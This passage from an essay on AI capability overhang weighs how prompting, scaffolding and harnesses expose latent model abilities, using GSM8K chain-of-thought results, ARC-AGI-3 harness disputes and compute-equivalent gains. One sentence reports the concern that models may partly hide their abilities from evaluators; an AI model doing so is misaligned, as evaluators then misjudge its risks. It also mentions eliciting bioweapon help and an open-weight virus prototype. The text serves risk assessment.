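Aschenbrenner mostly expects the underlying technology to improve gradually, with many improvements adding up to a fairly predictable trend. The essay does suggest a discontinuity in economic value. Companies would need to do a lot of work to fit half-capable models into their business, and might not have finished by the time an AI system arrived that could simply take over a remote job. Output could then jump even if ability had risen steadily.

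Another remark by Clark suggests that new abilities may not arrive suddenly. Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026) reports his comments on Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Clark said that work with existing models had led the company to expect such abilities to be "sort of inherent" in its next very large model, without the need to elicit them. If that pattern is common, good elicitation gives early warning of what the next model will do unaided. A trick found late may greatly improve an old model but add nothing to what the best models can already do.

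Most of the view's premises are empirical, and each could turn out to be wrong:

| Premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Testers find much less than later users do | Years of public use add little to the scores that testers got before release |
| Later methods work on earlier models | New methods help only models from about the same time or later |
| The latent capability is large | The best current methods barely improve a model from 2023 or 2024, at a similar running cost |
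| It would arrive suddenly | The best known score of an unchanged model rises through many small discoveries |
| Safety thresholds don't allow for it | Developers leave margins, and later discoveries stay within them |

However, no finite number of failures can refute the bare claim that some undiscovered prompt might work. Someone could refute Bowman's claim that no procedure can rule out surprises by inventing one that does. In a July 2026 talk on a forum run by OpenAI, the information theorist Lav Varshney argued that AI policy needs a technical theory of capability overhang. He suggested that proofs of what is and isn't possible could do more than historical analogy or extrapolation from past data. For now, anyone who wants to bound a model's latent capability mostly has to rely on experiments.

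### Models that nobody can recall

Hidden capabilities pose the greatest risk in open-weight models, which anyone can download. If users discover a dangerous capability in a model that a company runs on its own servers, the company can filter requests, retrain the model or withdraw it. Bowman notes that GPT-4 at first appeared able to teach laypeople to prepare biological weapons, and that OpenAI spent significant effort trying to remove this skill. If users later found a way to restore it, OpenAI could change the model again. The developer of an open-weight model could not change the copies people had already downloaded. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune them, so users may find hidden capabilities through light training as well as through prompts and scaffolds.

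A developer deciding whether to publish a model therefore has to guess the best performance anyone will get from it for as long as copies remain in use, which can exceed its score on release day. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) describes how researchers combined open-weight models with a harness to build a prototype of a self-spreading computer virus.

Alfour raises a related problem for proposals to pause AI development. During a pause, people could keep finding better ways to use existing models, and might learn only then how capable those models were. Governments might then want to withdraw some of them. They could order a company to switch off a model on its servers, but an order to delete every copy of a published model would be nearly impossible to enforce.

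The harm a late discovery could do depends on what else has changed by then. If an old model becomes good at finding software flaws, defenders with much stronger models may already have fixed most of the flaws it can find. Extra help with making a pathogen would be harder to counter this way.

Published weights are useful for settling the argument because they don't change. Researchers can apply each new method to weights from 2023 and measure how much the model's score rises. This is hard to do with models that companies keep on their own servers, because the companies update and retire them.

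## The view that progress has stayed continuous

Many researchers accept that models have latent capability but doubt that finding it breaks the trend of continuous progress. They argue that people are always looking for better prompts and scaffolds, so most discoveries are small, and the record of the best available performance already includes them.

In this view, progress can be fast and still be continuous. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes Paul Christiano, who expects AI able to produce 50% economic growth to come before AI able to produce 100% growth, probably by some years. The post adds that the gap needn't be years long for progress to count as continuous, as long as a somewhat weaker version comes first.

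### Christiano's argument

In 2023 Christiano argued that evaluators should publish more of what they learn about language-model agents, even though this might speed up AI development. He reasoned partly that ideas such as chain of thought are hard to miss, since several people found it independently soon after GPT-3's release. He thinks the technique didn't spread then because few people had access to GPT-3 and it didn't yet work very well. LangChain, a toolkit for building scaffolds, and AutoGPT, an early agent program, even became popular before they really worked.

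If model quality is usually the limit, a new idea does little at first and helps more as models improve. Christiano also expected tedious work on particular products, which adds up gradually, to matter more than general ideas.

The history of GPT-3 only partly fits this account, since the largest 2020 version could already benefit from written reasoning.

Christiano also argues that neglecting an area can lead to sudden gains in it later. If companies spend billions of dollars on larger models and only millions on agents, cheap improvements to agents pile up like "dry tinder". Once agents look valuable, companies invest heavily in them and developers find many of these improvements in quick succession. If people find some of the improvements earlier, fewer remain and the later burst is smaller.

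Christiano guessed that if better agents speed up AI progress by one day now, slower progress later would cancel about half a day of that gain. He was sympathetic to estimates of this loss from 0 to 0.9 days. The loss can't be positive for every kind of progress, since speeding up everything by a day makes everything happen a day sooner. It should be largest where investment is low and can still expand quickly.

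He also guessed that a day of safety work will be worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful. On those numbers, losing a day now and regaining half a day later roughly breaks even (0.5 × 2 = 1).

Overhangs can exist even if this argument is right. Christiano wrote that if existing models could already transform the world with the right agent design, noticing this would be overwhelmingly important. He thinks steady investment keeps overhangs small, so his view applies less well to areas that few people work on.

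In a related argument about reinforcement learning, Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale* (2025) claims that AI companies had been acquiring better training tasks all along, and that this probably drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. On this view, the existing trend already includes the effect of better tasks, which some people had expected to make capabilities jump.

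The trend in the best benchmark scores since 2020 already includes gains from prompting and scaffolding methods such as chain of thought, majority voting and tool use. Another discovery of similar size would keep scores on that trend. Discoveries would have to become larger or more frequent to break it.

### Has the overhang shrunk since GPT-4?

Several people made a version of this case in reply to Alfour's 2025 post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*. One commenter's best guess was that the overhang had shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now draws out most of the capabilities that are easy to reach. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. For example, a model that sometimes solves problems by checking its work learns to check by default, so users no longer need to prompt for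 it.

This should work best on tasks like those used in training. The commenter thought models might well underperform on messier tasks, where success is hard to check, but suggested a rough limit on the shortfall. Suppose an agent completes 80% of coding tasks that software can grade and 30% of equally demanding office tasks. If better elicitation could at most raise the office score to the coding score, the hidden capability is no more than about 50 percentage points. It's hard to tell, though, which tasks are equally demanding.

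The commenter also thought that spending as much on computation as a human worker would earn, or much more, might provide the capabilities of models 6 to 12 months early, but the expense would make them somewhat impractical. The commenter saw little room beyond this because GPT-5's high reasoning setting was already fairly expensive. Another participant pointed out that this doesn't follow, since an expensive setting can be good value and a still more expensive one can do much better.

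Alfour credited the success of coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code mainly to their scaffolding. A commenter replied that Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, with a minimal scaffold that offered only a command line, not far below the 74% given for comparison. The commenter also thought METR had gained little from its elicitation work compared with waiting six months for better-trained models.

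Coding may be a special case, though, because companies earn a lot from it and have worked hard on it. Another participant guessed that developers had put at least ten times as many hours into Claude Code's scaffold as into those for VendingBench and AI Village, two tests of agents on long tasks outside coding. The agents' mistakes in those tests might therefore reflect weak elicitation. Someone else replied that models might instead be worse at operating a graphical interface.

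The commenter who doubted that scaffolds matter much conceded that the rise of reasoning models had revealed an overhang in post-training, the training that follows pretraining. The commenter who thought the overall overhang had shrunk still found it plausible that a decent amount of effort could get much more help with biological weapons out of current models. Elicitation could therefore matter a great deal for one dangerous skill even if it had little effect on average scores.

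The overhang could also grow. One participant argued that today's elicitation methods will probably fail on sufficiently advanced models, perhaps gradually, and that developers may not notice. Some failures might come from models partly hiding their abilities, which would be hard to tell from ordinary poor performance.

A more useful reply proposed testing whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could, with maximum elicitation, match today's models. If the overhang is equivalent to 6 to 12 months of progress, the 6-month-old model should catch up and the 18-month-old one should not.

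### Measuring a jump in years

Whether a jump counts as a discontinuity depends on how fast scores were rising before. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* converts jumps in historical technologies into years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

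Subtracting the time that has passed can make the sudden release of an overhang count as no discontinuity. If a measure stalls for three years and then a single discovery brings it back to the old trend line, the discontinuity is zero, even if the discovery looked dramatic.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) defines a jump of at least ten years of progress as substantial and one of at least a hundred years as large. It reports ten events that clearly produced a jump of more than a century on some measure, and 53 events with smaller or less clear-cut jumps. The researchers deliberately looked for abrupt cases, so these counts show that large jumps happen but not how often.

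### Two baselines for the same result

PaLM-540B's 56.9% on GSM8K can look like a huge jump or a small one. Compared with the same model answering directly, it is a gain of 39 points. Compared with the best earlier system, the fine-tuned GPT-3 with a second model to check its answers, it is a gain of about 2. Wei and colleagues report the figures for both comparisons on five sets of maths problems:

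| Problem set | Best earlier system | PaLM, answer only | PaLM, with reasoning | Gain over same model | Gain over best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55% | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 | +1.9 |
| SVAMP | 57.4% | 69.4% | 79.0% | +9.6 | +21.6 |
| ASDiv | 75.3% | 72.1% | 73.9% | +1.8 | −1.4 |
| AQuA | 37.9% | 25.2% | 35.8% | +10.6 | −2.1 |
| MAWPS | 88.4% | 79.2% | 93.3% | +14.2 | +4.9 |

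(The paper gives MAWPS as +14.2 from unrounded scores.) On ASDiv and AQuA, PaLM with written reasoning didn't match the earlier record. SVAMP is the exception, because PaLM had already beaten the record by 12 points without written reasoning.

The GSM8K gains are hard to express as years of progress at the earlier rate because the benchmark was so new. AI Impacts requires at least two earlier data points to establish a trend. Wei and colleagues show two earlier systems for GSM8K, but both come from the same 2021 paper, so no time separates them and a rate can't be calculated.

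A gain of 1.9 points would equal ten years of earlier progress only if the record had been rising by less than 0.2 points a year, which is hard to believe in a field moving this fast. For the 39-point gain to equal ten years, the record would have to have been rising by 3.9 points a year.

The same-model comparison can also be set against a trend in model size. PaLM's answer-only scores were 4.9%, 9.6% and 17.9% at 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, roughly doubling with each tenfold increase in size. If that pattern had continued, a model about 43 times larger than PaLM-540B would have reached 56.9% without written reasoning. If scores had instead kept rising by about 7 points per tenfold increase, reaching 56.9% would have taken a model roughly 300,000 times larger.

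If the largest models grow tenfold every year, the gain equals 1.6 years of growth under the first assumption and 5.5 under the second. The second figure might count as a discontinuity under a looser standard of "several years", but neither reaches AI Impacts' threshold of ten years. With only three data points, the choice of curve affects the result more than anything else in the calculation.

The gain over the best earlier system was small partly because that system also wrote out its reasoning, which its developers had fine-tuned it to do on a large set of worked solutions. Chain-of-thought prompting got a similar score from eight examples, using a model that could also do many other tasks. Reaching the best score therefore took far less human effort, and a chart of that effort might show a sharp break even though the score itself hardly changed.

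The two-point figure also understates how quickly the record rose, though it rose in several steps. In the same tests, Codex with written reasoning scored 63.1%, 8 points above the earlier record. Wang and colleagues then reached 78.0% in 2022, 23 points above that same record, by taking the most common answer from 40 Codex samples.

The right baseline depends on the question. To forecast what the best AI systems can do, we should compare each result with the best earlier system, however its developers built it. AI Impacts does this by recording the best known performance at each date. On that baseline, chain of thought was one of several steps forward on GSM8K. But an evaluator judging whether PaLM was safe to release would need to compare results from the same model. If that evaluator had tested only direct answers, the estimate would have been 39 points too low, and knowing that another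 system scored 55% would not have corrected it.

The baselines also differ only where someone has already built a specialised system. GSM8K had one from the start, because the paper that introduced the benchmark also presented a system trained for it. On a task that nobody has worked on, a general model with a simple prompt may be the best system available, and a better prompt then raises the record by as much as it raises the model's score. The record is therefore most likely to jump on obscure tasks, and these may include dangerous ones that few people study openly.

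### Can a smooth curve cross a threshold?

Even if the best score rises smoothly, its effects might be abrupt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could arrive suddenly and kill everyone, made this objection in a debate with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). His example is a nuclear chain reaction, in which the multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next generation. If a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons, the expected number after 10,000 generations is about 22 million with a factor of 1.001, but only about 0.05 with a factor of 0.999, which means the reaction has almost certainly died out.

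A scaffold could cross a similar threshold. A coding agent might sometimes introduce new bugs as it fixes old ones. If each fix adds 1.1 bugs on average, the program tends to get worse the longer the agent works. If a better prompt lowers this to 0.9, the agent can clear ten bugs in an average of 100 fixes (10 ÷ (1 − 0.9)). A modest improvement in each fix can therefore make a useless agent useful.

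Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions usually come first, and that one can always find something "continuous on some level". But he denies that a system with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. In his account, DeepMind's first AlphaFold program for predicting protein shapes was not good enough to start replacing other methods, but AlphaFold 2 was.

Christiano replied that earlier systems could have done practically the same thing more slowly. If an AI system can improve itself explosively in a day, a system built years earlier should have been able to do it in a month, and would have done so first. Similarly, to clear ten bugs, the coding agent needs about 1,000 fixes if each fix adds 0.99 new bugs, about 100 if each adds 0.9, and 20 if each adds 0.5. Just below one new bug per fix, the agent can finish in theory but may cost too much to use. It becomes practical gradually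 as the rate falls.

In the same exchange, Yudkowsky gave an example closer to elicitation, in which an AI system starts working only after somebody tells its builders about a missing technique. Christiano agreed that this would happen "all the time for individual AI projects but not for sota" (the state of the art), because the leading projects have already made the easy improvements. The same distinction applies to PaLM's gain of 39 points and the record's gain of 2.

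Yudkowsky doubted that leading projects search so thoroughly. He argued that large fields often leave promising directions to a few people, and that a medium-sized team with little direct competition built AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, even though companies were spending billions on software in general. The slow spread of chain of thought supports his view, but the GSM8K results support Christiano's, since researchers had reached nearly the same score with another method.

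Christiano's reply is weaker for prompts than for new models. Training a better model takes months, so people have time to see what the weaker one can do, but someone can replace a bad prompt with a good one in minutes. Any warning then has to come from trying the good prompt on weaker models. The middle-sized PaLM scored 9.6% on GSM8K when it answered directly and 29.9% when it wrote out its reasoning, so people would have needed to try written reasoning on it to have good reason to expect a high score from the largest PaLM.

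## Whether capability belongs to the model or to the whole system

Both sides of the overhang debate usually discuss what a *model* can do. Other researchers think the model is the wrong thing to measure, because it always does long tasks with a harness, tools and a budget, and a score describes the whole combination. On this view, PaLM-540B's scores of 17.9% and 56.9% on GSM8K belong to two systems that share the same weights, and neither is the model's real score.

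*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) writes a benchmark score as B(M, H), which depends on both the model M and the harness H. At each step of a long task, the model has only the information that the harness puts into its context window, including any record of earlier steps. If a tool fails, the model can't correct the failure unless the harness reports it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a better model makes fewer errors but that recovering from them depends on the harness. That seems too strong, since a better model can presumably do more with the same error message, just as the largest PaLM gained far more than the smallest from the same worked examples.

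There are still good reasons to measure the model alone. A company that buys access to a model often builds its own harness, so a score obtained with a different one may be of little use to it. A forecaster who plots scores against training compute wants to know how much the compute improved the model. A high score may also be due more to the people who wrote the harness than to the model. In The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests, argues that ordinary people can take on a new task without hand-crafted help, so a generally intelligent machine shouldn't need it either.

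### A test made of unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, released in March 2026. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The controls vary by game and can include up to five keys, an undo and clicking on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to find out by experiment what the shapes are, what the controls do and what counts as winning, then apply this in a series of harder levels.

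According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize scores each level by dividing the number of moves a typical successful human needed by the number the AI system needed, then squaring the result. A system that needs twice as many moves as the human therefore gets 25% for the level. Reasoning doesn't count as a move, and beating the human earns a small bonus. ARC Prize stops a run once it has used five times the human number of moves, when the level would be worth only 4%.

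Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A system that matches the human baseline on three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15 = 40%. It could also score 40% by finishing all five levels with about 1.6 times as many moves as the baseline. The score therefore measures how efficiently a player learns new games, not the share of games solved. The human baseline for a level leaves out everyone who failed to finish it, so an average person scores below 100%. OpenAI estimates from the published game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

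Anyone can play the 25 public games, and the other 110 are private. ARC Prize uses 55 of the private games to test models that run on companies' own servers. It calls this set semi-private because testing a model sends the games to those servers. The official leaderboard shows only semi-private scores, and at launch every leading model scored below 1%.

### What GPT-5.6 Sol forgot between moves

In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the best official score on ARC-AGI-3 to 7.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 soon raised it to 30.2%. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 38.3% on the same games after the company changed how the harness handled the model's memory, without changing the weights.

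Sol reasons privately before each reply. The official harness kept the replies and discarded the private reasoning after every move. An invented example shows why this hurts:

1. The model studies the first grid. It guesses that a small blue square is the player and that a shrinking bar shows how many moves are left. It plans to press left, then up, to test the first guess.
2. It replies with "left" and perhaps a short note. The harness saves the reply and deletes the reasoning.
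3. The game returns a new grid, in which the blue square has moved left. The model can see what it pressed and what happened, but its guess about the bar and its plan to press up next are gone.
4. It has to interpret the whole grid again. It may reach a different guess this time, or repeat an experiment that it has already done.

The same thing happens at the next move and the one after that, so Sol can't build on the reasoning it has already done. Li and colleagues' small transformers failed at the cup problem for a similar reason when they couldn't read back the arrangements they had already worked out.

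The official harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most 42 grids, even at one character per cell. After a few dozen moves, the record no longer included the start of the game. That is a serious handicap in games where later levels build on rules learned in earlier ones.

OpenAI kept the private reasoning from move to move. It also replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises the history when it gets too long and lets the model continue from the summary. Sol then reasoned less before each move, followed its plans more consistently, and used about a sixth as many output tokens. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

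OpenAI reports one score for both changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. But the result is strong evidence that the 13.3% came largely from forgetting and that Sol could learn the games much better than its official score suggested.

OpenAI argues that evaluators should test models in the form that people use. It trains its models with access to their past reasoning, and both ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex (not the older Codex model that Gao and colleagues tested), retain reasoning and use compaction. Few users of those products would encounter the set-up in which Sol scored 13.3%. But if each company's models were tested in a different set-up, differences in scores could come from the set-ups rather than the models.

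ARC Prize at first defended its standard set-up as the fair way to compare companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, the standard set-up had not treated the companies equally. Chollet then accepted general-purpose settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the benchmark. He conceded that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair, but thought this was acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost.

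### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives semi-private scores for six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it replies. Costs here are rounded to the nearest $100:

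| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points above its best score with the Standard harness. The adapter also cost less at every setting. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took a little over a quarter of the time. The adapter thus raised the score while reducing computation, whereas many elicitation methods raise scores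 by using more.

Reasoning effort moved the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness but by only 3 with the adapter. A company deciding whether to pay for more reasoning would draw opposite conclusions from the two sets of scores. However, the adapter scores were so close to 100% that extra effort could hardly raise them. Small differences probably mean little, since ARC Prize's policy is to run each test only once. Having one run per setting also makes it hard to interpret the odd result that low effort did worse than none.

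The budget is also part of the system. The testing policy caps a run at $10,000, and all twelve runs in the table cost more than that. If the set still has 55 games, the 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize calls this a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra has artificial general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world.

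ARC Prize views the Standard harness as a way to compare models on the same bare interface, and the adapter as a way to measure how well a model does with the memory its developer built for it. The foundation now reports both results, with labels.

This is a sensible way to report the scores, but 62.7% is not a score for the model alone, because the Standard harness also affects the result. Doing well with it depends partly on the model writing itself good notes. That is a real skill, and ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should manage under these conditions. But the human testers didn't need notes to remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. ARC Prize says it aims to give people and machines the same test, and the adapter arguably comes closer to doing that.

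The boundary between the model and the harness is also unclear. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a company may run its own tools behind the interface customers use, where testers can't see them. It also predicts that the best general ideas from outside harnesses will move behind that interface, as chain of thought did. The same idea could then be counted as part of the harness at first and as part of the model later.

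### Human insight built into a harness

A score that belongs only to the whole system may not measure the model at all. ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves that humans had recorded, so all of the problem-solving happened before the test began.

ARC Prize therefore excludes from its official leaderboard any harness whose makers knew the games being tested, and any harness with strategies designed for ARC-AGI-3 in general. A separate *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* accepts general-purpose harnesses, whose makers mostly report their own scores.

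To support this policy, *ARC-AGI-3* describes an experiment in which outside researchers built harnesses around three public games before seeing the others. One team, at Duke University, let the model write Python code to search the record of its earlier moves. On a version of the game TR87, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concludes that success with a specially built harness doesn't carry over to unseen games.

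The example doesn't fully support that conclusion. TR87 wasn't one of the three games the researchers worked from, so the Duke harness seems to have carried over to one new game and failed on another. Searching one's own history with code could also help with many long tasks besides puzzle games. Under Chollet's rule, the same method could be prohibited when a university team builds it for the benchmark and allowed once a company offers it to every customer.

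Harnesses built for a specific purpose can produce very large gains. In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, introduced one called Schema. It has the model write a game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and plan its moves inside the program. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. Other harnesses, such as the one in Karten's *Continual Harness*, change themselves as they run.

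Schema's score should be discounted because Zeng and colleagues used a higher reasoning effort to rerun every game that scored below 80, then kept the better result. They also reported the score themselves, on games that anyone could study beforehand. Even so, the reruns are unlikely to explain most of the rise from 38.3% to 95.4%. Sol could evidently do far more on these games than either of the lower scores indicated, but only after skilled people had worked out a good procedure for it to follow. That result is relevant to misuse, since skilled people may also help a model do harm. But it is much weaker evidence that Sol could handle an unfamiliar problem by itself, which is what ARC Prize wants to measure.

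### The harness gap and the gap between models

Any test of whether the choice of harness matters more than the choice of model should use the same set of games. The Decoder reported that Sol's 38.3% beat Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score came from the public games and Opus 5's from the official leaderboard, which uses semi-private games.

There is no simple way to convert one kind of score into the other. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the private ones, and Sol scored higher on them. But in its later testing policy, ARC Prize describes the public games as harder than the semi-private set and expects semi-private scores to be higher.

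When Astra came out, news reports, including TNW's, made another misleading comparison by putting its 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%. Both are semi-private scores, but Astra had the adapter and Sol didn't. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, a difference of 55 points. Switching Astra to the adapter added another 37. In this case the newer model made the bigger difference, but the harness still accounts for a large part of the 92-point gap.

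Even that split depends on whether we count the change of model or the addition of the adapter first. To know how much better Astra is than Sol when both have an adapter, we would need Sol's semi-private score with one. We can't use the 38.3% because it comes from the public games.

Among models released at about the same time, the harness looks more important. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports scores that ARC Prize released on 4 December:

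| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |

On ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the Standard harness, at 81.2%, while GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% with an adapter. Which company is ahead therefore depends on whether the comparison uses the Standard harness or allows adapters.

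Zhang and colleagues predict this pattern. They argue that, for long tasks and models of similar ability, scores often vary at least as much with the harness as with the model. They propose testing this by splitting the variance of the scores, a standard measure of their spread, into parts due to the model, the harness, and how well particular models and harnesses suit each other.

In the table's four scores, the harness accounts for about 88% of the variance and the model for about 8%. The overall average is 79.4. The two models average 85.2 and 73.7 across harnesses, each about 5.75 points from the overall average, so the model contributes about 5.75² ≈ 33 to the variance. The two harnesses average 60.1 and 98.8 across models, each about 19.35 points away, so the harness contributes about 19.35² ≈ 374. The total variance is about 428, and the remaining 20 or so comes from how well particular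 models and harnesses work together.

Four scores are too few to settle the matter, and these ones favour the harness because both models score near the maximum with an adapter, which hides any difference between them. Google's adapter also isn't the same software as OpenAI's. More fundamentally, the answer depends on which harnesses and models one includes. Adding a badly broken harness would pull every score obtained with it towards zero and raise the harness's share of the variance, but we would learn nothing about good harnesses. Similarly, replacing Gemini 4 Argon with a model as weak as GPT-5.6 Sol would raise the model's share. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of comparable ability for this reason, but they can't give one ratio that holds for every choice of harnesses.

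### Proposals to disclose the harness or test several

Zhang and colleagues want everyone who publishes an agent's score to publish the harness as well, including how it builds the context, handles tool calls and checks outputs. Testers could then compare models by running them all in one fixed harness, which gives a clear ranking that may hold only for that harness. Or they could use several harnesses and report how often the ranking changes.

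Disclosure needs to cover the task as well as the harness. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) builds tests from ARC-AGI-3 and two other benchmarks, and counts a change to the game's description, images or permitted actions as a different test. This is stricter than disclosing the harness alone, because two teams could run identical agents on the same game but give them different information about it.

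Companies also revise scores after publishing them. TNW reports that OpenAI gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6% in a draft for journalists and 99.99% in the live announcement. The lower figure matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, and the higher one is close to its result at high effort. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI data company Snorkel AI has suggested requiring companies to explain what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

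In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) used data from 22 benchmarks of AI agents to estimate how reliable each ranking was on a scale from 0 to 1. A ranking at 1 would stay the same if somebody repeated the evaluation under new conditions of the same kind. Rankings of complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold, scored between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84.

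Whether to measure the model or the whole system depends largely on how the result will be used. If a model works unusually well with one scaffold, that is useful to someone who plans to deploy the pair, but it is noise to someone who wants to rank models in general. Existing benchmarks are mostly good for evaluating a specific pair and often bad for ranking models.

Adding more tasks barely helps with the second. Hardy and colleagues show that, with unlimited tasks on one benchmark, the reliability of a model ranking approaches

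V ÷ (V + F ÷ n)

where V is how much the models truly differ on average across scaffolds, F is how much particular models suit particular scaffolds, and n is the number of scaffolds. Suppose V and F are equal. With one scaffold the reliability can never exceed 0.5, however many tasks the benchmark has. With two scaffolds the limit is 0.67, and with five it is 0.83. In the real data, even infinitely many extra tasks of the same kind would have raised reliability by no more than about 0.10. Nine of the benchmarks come from one large public leaderboard, and none of those nine had tested its models with more than three scaffolds.

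## How large the gains from scaffolding are on a fixed model

Benchmark points are a poor unit for comparing techniques, because five points may be easy to gain on a new test and nearly impossible on one where models already score 95%. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted gains into equivalent amounts of training compute. Later researchers ran the same model in several scaffolds on the same tasks, and a few also measured how much a system's score varies between repeated runs. Their results seem to conflict. Some found gaps of 20 or 30 points, or hundredfold differences in cost, while others found almost no difference.

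### Gains measured in training compute

Davidson and colleagues calculate a technique's compute-equivalent gain in four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure its score with the technique.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a similar model would need to reach the higher score without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

These estimates use scores from published papers rather than new experiments. The papers rarely include a model of exactly the right size, so many of the estimates are lower bounds. For example, Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and maths, although GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train, roughly 20 times the 1.5 × 10²² or so used for Toolformer's base model. On those tests, Toolformer's tools were therefore worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. However,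 the two models come from different developers, so part of that gain may be due to other differences in training.

The PaLM results give a similar bound for chain of thought. On GSM8K, the 62-billion-parameter model using chain of thought easily beat the 540-billion-parameter model answering directly. The larger model has almost nine times as many parameters, so if both learned from about the same amount of text, it also took almost nine times as much compute to train.

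| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Measured on | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 | A set of language-understanding tests | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Chain of thought | More than 9 | Many benchmarks | About 10 times |
| LATS, a coding agent | More than 10 | Short programming problems | About 80 times |
| Toolformer | More than 20 | Facts, maths and dates | Unchanged |
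| A trained verifier that picks from 100 solutions | More than 26 | A maths benchmark | About 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned data, plus a majority vote | More than 2,000 | Two maths benchmarks | More than 64 times |

Only the first three techniques leave all weights unchanged. Most techniques in the full survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would.

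Such a factor can be converted into years by dividing its logarithm by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor in training compute. If the compute behind leading models grows fourfold a year, a gain of 5 equals about 1.2 years of growth, and a gain of 20 about 2.2 years. If compute grows tenfold a year, the same gains equal 0.7 and 1.3 years. Developers also improve their algorithms and data every year, so the gains would equal less time when measured against overall progress.

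AI Impacts counts a jump as a substantial discontinuity if it equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. At fourfold annual growth, a technique would need a compute-equivalent gain of about a million (4¹⁰ ≈ 1,050,000). None of the published figures comes close, although the true gain could be larger where a figure is only a lower bound.

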